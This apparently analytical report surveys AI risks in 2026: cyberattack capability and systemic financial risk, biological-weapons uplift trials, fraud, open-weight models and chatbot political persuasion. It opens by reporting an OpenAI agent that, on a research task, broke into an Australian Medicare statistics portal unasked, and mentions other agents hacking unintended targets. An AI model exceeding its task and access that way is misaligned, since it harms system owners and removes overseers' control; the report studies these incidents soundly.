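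The breach of an Australian government website did the least technical damage of the three incidents, but it is in one respect the most worrying, because the agent had not been told to hack anything. The agents in the other two incidents had been, though not the targets they ended up hacking. OpenAI's researchers had asked this agent to look into public spending on medicines, Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). On 19 June, the agent failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

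Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Government security staff confirmed five days later that the flaw existed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had not been strongly protected. He was concerned that the agent had bypassed the protection without anyone asking it to.

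### Can outsiders trust the companies' accounts?

Some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Critics had said much the same when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. The suspicion is reasonable when a company is the only source for an incident that makes its product look powerful, as in the espionage case. It is a poor explanation for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI reported that breach quietly and late, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded with an inquiry into whether the company could face criminal charges.

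Incidents that companies miss are a bigger problem than incidents they may exaggerate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching back through billions of agent runs, nearly two months after it happened, and Australia's security agencies had not detected it. The Institute caught its own agents because general network monitoring picked up odd traffic, not because anyone was watching the test. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on who has looked for them, including whether companies search their own records.

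## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks spread through a whole economy?

An attack becomes systemic if it hits something that many organisations share, frightens the customers of firms that were not attacked, or strikes so many targets at once that there is nobody left to help. Shared technology has already failed on a very large scale without any attacker. It is much less clear how much AI has raised the chance of such a failure, and the warnings from financial authorities sound more certain than their data justify.

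### Shared suppliers

Banks, shops and hospitals use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks. A common-cause failure happens when many organisations fail at once because they depend on the same software, supplier or model. This shared dependence can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average amount of damage.

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, so that on average one fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. Now suppose instead that the firms all depend on one supplier and fail only when it does, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The average is still one failure a year, but all 100 firms now fail together, once every 100 years on average.

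Real firms fall between these extremes, but even slight dependence on a shared supplier makes mass failure much more likely. If the supplier accounts for only a tenth of each firm's risk, all 100 still fail together about once in a thousand years, which is roughly 13,000 times as likely as ten or more failing independently. A regulator who checked the firms one by one would see the same 1% risk however much they depended on the supplier.

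AI increases the risk of an attack spreading if it helps attackers find flaws in widely used software. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argue that this is the main danger to financial stability. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones that reach many more targets in a short time. Shared software may also be hard to identify. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) points out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the EU's register of financial firms' technology suppliers may miss open-source components further down the supply chain.

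### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Firms that had no dealings with one another stopped working on the same day because they used the same security software. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

That figure leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and most companies in other countries. Still, it is only about 0.02% of annual American output, so a failure can spread widely without seriously damaging the economy as a whole. But unlike CrowdStrike, which wanted its customers back online, an attacker would try to keep them offline and might permanently destroy their data.

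Cloud providers can fail in the same way. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions.

### Panic and overload

In finance, harm can also reach institutions that nobody attacked. Customers who hear that one bank's systems are down may doubt their own bank, and they can now move their deposits by phone. The ESRB worries most about repeated outages, which could make the whole system look fragile even if each is short. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Adrian and colleagues cite failures in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025, and neither set off a bank run.

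Separate attacks can also do more harm if they come close together. Suppose specialist teams can rebuild 20 firms at a time and each job takes two weeks. If attackers hit 100 firms evenly over a year, every firm gets help immediately. If they hit all 100 in the same week, the last 20 firms wait eight weeks before anyone starts work, and some will not survive that long without their systems.

The ESRB expects a surge in attacks to overload incident response. The US National Vulnerability Database is already overloaded. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, in April 2026 it stopped giving every reported flaw the same attention and began to prioritise flaws that attackers are known to use and software that is critical or used by the federal government. Most of the pressure came before the newest AI models, since submissions had already risen 263% between 2020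 and 2025.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

The most prominent warning came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, which monitors the global financial system. He told the G20's finance ministers in August that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for that system, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). His warning is a well-placed official's judgement rather than a measurement. In its published summary, the FSB (2026) claims only that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks.

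In July the ESRB was blunter, calling the new models a "structural increase in systemic cyber risk" and saying it expected attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. Its evidence on what the models can do comes largely from the UK government's tests on simulated networks, and the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. It also describes three hypothetical ways a crisis might unfold but gives no probabilities.

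Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimate that a full attack costs $5,000–$10,000 to run on Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other frontier models and as little as $50–$100 on the cheapest models (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). These figures cover the text a model processes whether or not the attack succeeds, so using a cheaper model may not make a successful attack cheaper.

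They also count the critical flaws that researchers and companies report, which rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn that the rise partly reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws. The count also doesn't measure attacks, because people often report a flaw so that its owner can fix it.

Their strongest argument for public action does not depend on these figures. If hundreds of banks use the same code, a bank that pays to find a flaw in it gets only a small part of the benefit. Each bank will therefore tend to search too little, even if all would gain from a joint effort.

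### How much time do defenders have?

The most striking figure of the year came from the IMF in October. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that in more than 70% of cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it. The share was less than half as large in 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days. (They also warn about heavy borrowing to invest in AI, which is a separate risk.)

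The 70% figure covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which make up one or two in every hundred published flaws.

The figure probably comes from Zero Day Clock, a website that Adrian and colleagues used for a similar chart in June. The site measures the time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploit. In *Zero Day Clock*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) disputes the site's dates. They come from a public catalogue that records when a flaw was added, which can be long after its details were first published. If attackers first exploit the flaw in between, the site wrongly counts it as a "zero-day", a flaw exploited on or before the day of its disclosure. The site listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on, listed 89.

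The figures for recent years also make exploitation look faster than it is. The security company StackHawk (2026) points out that a flaw published in 2026 may not be exploited until 2029, so the 2026 figures can include only the fast cases, while the 2021 figures also include flaws that took up to five years to be exploited.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck avoids most of this problem by grouping flaws by when evidence of an attack first appeared, regardless of the flaw's age. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) finds that 23% of these flaws in the first half of 2026 were attacked on or before the day they were published. The share was 29% in 2025, and his earlier report, *State of Exploitation 2026*, gives a 2024 figure close to 23%. Zero Day Clock uses VulnCheck's data among its sources, so if the IMF's figure comes from Zero Day Clock, differences in method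 probably explain most of the gap between 70% and 23%.

Garrity's data do show some acceleration. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. I put much more weight on that fall than on the IMF's, from 300 days to almost none. But neither Garrity's figures nor Zero Day Clock's measure how long a provider had to write a patch, because both start at publication. Researchers often tell the provider privately first, and may give it up to 90 days.

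### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more once both have adapted to it. Faster discovery of flaws should help defenders who own the code, because they can search it before release, while attackers often have only the finished program. One patch can also close the same hole for every customer. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general.

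An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time. Defenders also need time to fix a flaw after they find it. A bank may have to wait for a supplier to write the patch, then test it before installing it on a system that handles payments. Some old equipment will never get a patch.

A patch can help attackers at first. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, they can find the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. The ESRB says current models can turn a known flaw into a working attack in well under a day. A bank that takes a week to test the patch is therefore exposed for most of that week, but skipping the tests risks an outage. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike outage as a warning against rushing updates.

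Because of these delays, AI may make software less safe in the short run even if it makes it safer in the long run. Suppose a popular program has 500 hidden flaws, and AI finds 400 of them in one month for both attackers and defenders. Until customers install the fixes, attackers have hundreds of new ways in. Afterwards, only 100 flaws remain and the program is safer than before.

The ESRB expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, but it bases this on earlier technological shifts and gives no data. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the supply of flaws will shrink or each new model will find more. I think the ESRB is probably right about well-maintained software and wrong about much of the rest, because organisations that never update their machines are exposed to newly found flaws but don't get the fixes. Adrian and colleagues expect poorer countries to be more exposed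 for a similar reason, since they use the same global software with fewer people to patch it. They also recommend dividing networks into sealed sections, so that an intruder who exploits a flaw before it is patched cannot reach everything else.

The short-run danger also depends on who has the best models. In *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026), the IMF wrote that the risk was being held back by the limited availability of these models and by specialised banking software, which is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly, and the first largely has, as the release of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Meanwhile, some defenders have lost access. The ESRB complains that US export controls cut European institutions off from Anthropic's latest models.

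### Has AI already raised total losses?

There is no good evidence that AI-enabled cyberattacks have spread through a whole economy. Showing how much AI added to losses would require measuring them and estimating what attackers would have taken or destroyed without it. Financial authorities argue that such a spread is possible, based mainly on what models can do, what attacks cost and how fast attackers move.

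Data breaches rose in 2025, but the records seldom show which tools the attackers used. In Verizon's latest annual report, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The data end in October 2025, months before Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence that AI caused the change. The IMF had already warned of a growing risk of extreme losses in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024), so higher losses now might only continue an older trend.

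CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity by AI-using attackers in 2025 than in 2024, a figure Adrian and colleagues repeat. The increase shows that attackers have adopted AI, but many of them would have attacked without it.

Garrity comes closest to testing this. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number newly known to be exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, only slightly more than in 2024 or 2025. Garrity calls AI's impact "real but modest", and his company sells information about exploited flaws, so it has little reason to play down the danger. But he counts flaws rather than victims or money, and one flaw in a widely used program can do more harm than a hundred obscure ones. His data also stop in June, before the strongest open-weight models appeared, and evidence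 of an attack often surfaces months later.

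## How much does AI help people commit other serious crimes or build weapons?

Biological and chemical weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but attacks with them are so rare that researchers have to estimate AI's contribution from tests and experiments. Fraud, impersonation, extortion and fake sexual images hurt people every day, usually one victim at a time. Examples of these crimes are easy to find, but there are few reliable figures on how much of the harm depends on AI.

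The remedy also depends on the type of harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends fast response and containment for harms that happen often. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

### Tests on a screen

The easiest way to study a model's biological ability is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical laboratory problems written by virologists and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Experts average about 22%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to its system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 52% for both Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

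Small score differences on this test mean little. When Anthropic changed how it ran the VCT, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. A bigger problem is that experts wrote the questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Longer computer tasks come closer to real research. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. OpenAI's o4-mini-high also wrote and ran instructions for a robot in a real laboratory, and the robot successfully assembled DNA. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but this was one procedure in a laboratory that researchers had already equipped.

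Automatic grading can also mislead. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. Designs that would not work biologically can pass the test, and designs that might work can fail it.

None of these tests measures uplift, because no person is using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

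A ratio like 4.16 doesn't measure how good the novices became, because a rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% would both produce it.

Earlier trials found less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Two trials from 2024, including one with 30 experts using Claude 3, found no significant uplift. A later trial found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Better models probably explain part of the change, but the trials also used different tasks and participants.

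### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage persists in hands-on laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

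Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks together modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

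The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

That range is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

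The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- Growing cells: 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- Regular attenders: among the 128 people who came to at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was significant (P = 0.025).
- Partial progress: the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
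- All tasks combined: a statistical model put the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times the success rate, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

These findings deserve less weight than the main result. The researchers tested only for improvement, which makes a significant improvement easier to find, and the result for regular attenders was one of several comparisons. They also chose the combined analysis after they knew how few people had finished. Still, so many small differences in the same direction make it unlikely that AI was useless.

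The participants' records suggest why AI did not help more. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like.

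The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. But members of a real group could take longer than eight weeks, help one another and practise at home, which the trial's rules prevented.

A large effect in the laboratory might lead to a smaller one outside it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This estimate is a judgement, and forecasters had overestimated how many people would complete the trial.

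### Experts and newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the trial ended, and several generations of models have followed it. Repeating the trial with current models could give different results, especially if they make fewer mistakes about materials.

How much a chatbot helps may depend on what the user already knows, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also suggests. A trained biologist, for example, already has the manual skills that are hard to learn from a chatbot, and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field, which a chatbot can explain well.

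AI can add more danger by helping a group whose chance of success rises by a smaller ratio. Suppose AI triples a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and raises a skilled team's from 20% to 30%. The team's chance rises by only half, but that is a gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the novice. The total risk also depends on how many people in each group would try, and there are far more novices than skilled teams.

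### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before such questions are answered. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, which failed to show a large effect, because the companies acted on a possibility that nobody had ruled out.

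Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

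Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold but treats the model as if it did. It therefore filters conversations in real time, controls who gets exemptions and guards the model against theft. With these measures, it considers the catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

Anthropic has judged that no model crosses CB-2, although in June 2026 it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

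Much of the evidence for these decisions is expert opinion. For Mythos 5.1, specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Because opinions varied this much, the ratings could depend as much on which experts are chosen as on which model they test.

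Anthropic also gave five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This is the clearest sign that a model can substitute for some expertise, but there were only five teams, and none worked without the model for comparison.

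Seven of the nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model. Such opinions are weak evidence, because in the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it helped.

The newest model, Mythos 5.2, did better in a similar exercise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that the 16 hours of work done with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below CB-2. He objects that the company has not explained what result would put a model above CB-2, and he doubts that incremental comparisons like this one would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

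Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also changed the higher threshold during 2026, so judgements from different months may be based on different thresholds. The company that sells the model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

### Suspected weapons research

Some evidence now comes from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, conventional weapons and biology. Five case studies concern researchers whose work with Anthropic's models could have helped develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned accounts as a result.

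The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic was more cautious. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that vaccine research can look much like weapons research, and that the company said it had deliberately erred on the side of suspicion.

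These cases are evidence that trained scientists ask frontier models for help with worrying work. They do not show what the scientists intended, or how much more Claude helped them than other tools would have. But they suggest that experts are at least as important to study as novices, who have been the participants in most uplift trials.

### Fraud, extortion and sexual images

Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that AI-made child sexual abuse material and deepfake sexual violence now circulate more often, with women and children suffering most, though its summary gives no figure for the increase.

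Police forces, banks and child-protection hotlines count reports, but it is hard to tell from a report whether AI was involved. A grandmother who sends money after a call from her "grandson" may never learn whether the voice was an AI clone or a person doing an impression. Analysts can look for traces of AI in an image, though this gets harder as fakes improve. AI companies can search their own records, but they can't learn from them whether a scam worked or what criminals did with another company's model.

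The number of crimes that would have happened without AI is just as uncertain. Suppose police record 1,000 phone frauds in a year and find signs of AI in 300 of them. If criminals would have committed 240 of those anyway, AI added 60 crimes. If police also missed 200 that only AI made possible, it added 260. The count of 300 overstates AI's effect in both cases, and how carefully police look for AI could affect that count more than any change in crime.

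AI can increase fraud by making scams cheaper to attempt, even if no single scam becomes more convincing. Suppose a phone call has a one in 10,000 chance of extracting $2,000, which makes it worth 20 cents on average. A criminal who pays people a dollar per call would lose money, but one who uses an AI system that costs five cents per call would make a profit. Fraudsters would then target people they used to ignore.

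AI's contribution is easier to see with sexual images. Someone with no editing skill can turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a realistic nude image, and the victim suffers even if every viewer knows that it is fake. Offenders can then use the image for extortion. Sexual images of children who do not exist cause further harm, because investigators may spend time searching for them instead of for real victims.

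### When small crimes become systemic

A million separate thefts cause a very large loss, but they are systemic in the sense used here only if the harm spreads beyond the victims. This can happen when the thefts make other people stop relying on voices, documents or faces on a screen.

It makes sense to believe an urgent call from a relative if one such call in 10,000 is fake, but to hang up and ring back if one in five is. A relative in real trouble who has borrowed a stranger's phone may then get no help. This loss of trust harms even people who never lose money to fraud. The harm could grow while fraud statistics improve, because suspicious people are harder to defraud.

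Identity checks can fail more abruptly. If hundreds of banks buy the same face-matching software, criminals who learn to fool it can open false accounts at all of them. The same kind of common-cause failure makes shared software dangerous in cyberattacks. Banks could go back to checking customers in person, but that would be hard on people who live far from a branch.

These effects are plausible but so far unmeasured, and totals of stolen money don't capture them. Useful evidence would include how often people reject genuine calls, how much firms spend on extra checks and how many honest customers those checks turn away.

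### Open-weight models

Most of the safeguards described above depend on the model running on the developer's computers, where the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, and an August update cut these interventions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions: Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, for which organisations must apply.

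A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without any outside filter. They can also run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, so an investigation like Anthropic's of the five biology cases would have had no records to search. The developer cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data offers more lasting protection, but a user can still give the model the missing documents.

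Such models are already in wide use. They handled about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter in late 2025, according to data cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). OpenRouter gives developers access to many models, so its customers are not typical of everyone who uses AI.

Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and a small firm or a poorer country can adapt one without paying for every query. Outside researchers can examine how the model works, and users keep access when a supplier changes its terms. Supplier restrictions already affect biology research. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) had to use the older Claude Sonnet 4 to test how well AI retrieves virus data, because Anthropic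 restricts biology on its newer models.

A new open model should be judged by what it adds to the models people can already download. Restricting the next release would probably do little to prevent fake sexual images, because people already have capable image generators on their own computers. Laws against making and sharing the images, and rules for the sites and apps that supply them, would probably do more.

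For biological weapons, releasing a model could still make a real difference if it were the first of its kind without controls. At CB-1, that difference may be shrinking. DeepSeek, which is known for publishing its models' weights, has a model that scores more than twice the expert average on the VCT and only six points below Mythos 5.1. A high test score doesn't show that someone could build a weapon with the model's help, but safeguards on closed models protect less once an unguarded model is nearly as good. Anthropic judges that even its best models fall short of CB-2, so governments and developers still have time to decide what to do before anyone publishes a model that reaches it. Few governments are ready to make that decision. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

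## Can conversation with an AI change political opinions?

A conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale when researchers pay people to take part. Most of the effect fades within months, and an eight-week test in more ordinary use found a far smaller effect. The evidence on persuasion is more direct than the evidence on weapons, because researchers can safely let an AI try to persuade thousands of volunteers.

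### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Suppose the average rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect is 10 points, because the control group's 2-point rise happened without any persuasion. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

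An effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved a little, not that 10 people in 100 changed sides. Other researchers count how many people support a policy, which can produce much larger numbers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured the effect of one conversation both ways. Average opinion moved by half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's length, while support for the policy moved by 21 percentage points.

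### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from UK adults after conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much different features added.

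| Feature | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's later training | Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Tuning for persuasion | Open-weight models with and without a second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Prompt | An instruction to use facts and evidence, against one simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
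| Personalisation | With and without information about the user | 0.4 |

Personalisation mattered least, although many people fear tailored propaganda. The researchers tried giving models the participant's explanation of their view, and training them on details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point.

Tuning matters for regulation because it is cheap. It raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules that cover only frontier models would miss such a model.

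One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

Gains in persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

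### Candidates in three elections

In a Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' candidate preferences before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans took part, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). A chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who opposed the promoted candidate by about 10 points.

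Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before. A further experiment in Massachusetts fits that explanation, because the effect reached double digits on a less familiar question, whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later.

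The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts, and most claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A campaign could therefore mislead voters with a commercial model without instructing it to make false claims.

### Is AI better at this than people?

Until recently, conversation with an AI did not seem to change political opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found that AI was roughly as persuasive as humans. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in those studies.

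Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people who had strong incentives to persuade. The most persuasive were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then studied the AI in two four-hour sessions, but it still out-persuaded them by 4.1 points.

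At an unusually long follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

AI also outperforms political advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower university fees, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, and campaigns can show videos to people who would never agree to a seven-turn debate.

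### Why does it work?

The leading explanation is that AI can produce many relevant claims very quickly. In the Science experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

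Participants did not seem to notice whether the claims were true. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Neither result shows that lies persuade better than truth. In the Science experiments, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

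Several findings count against this explanation. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to argue from facts and found no overall benefit. It slightly increased Claude's effect but cut GPT-5's from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but conversations that urged people to do something were more persuasive. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action because someone already seems to agree. The limit on length and speed also changed how much the AI could explain, so it does not isolate the effect of claims.

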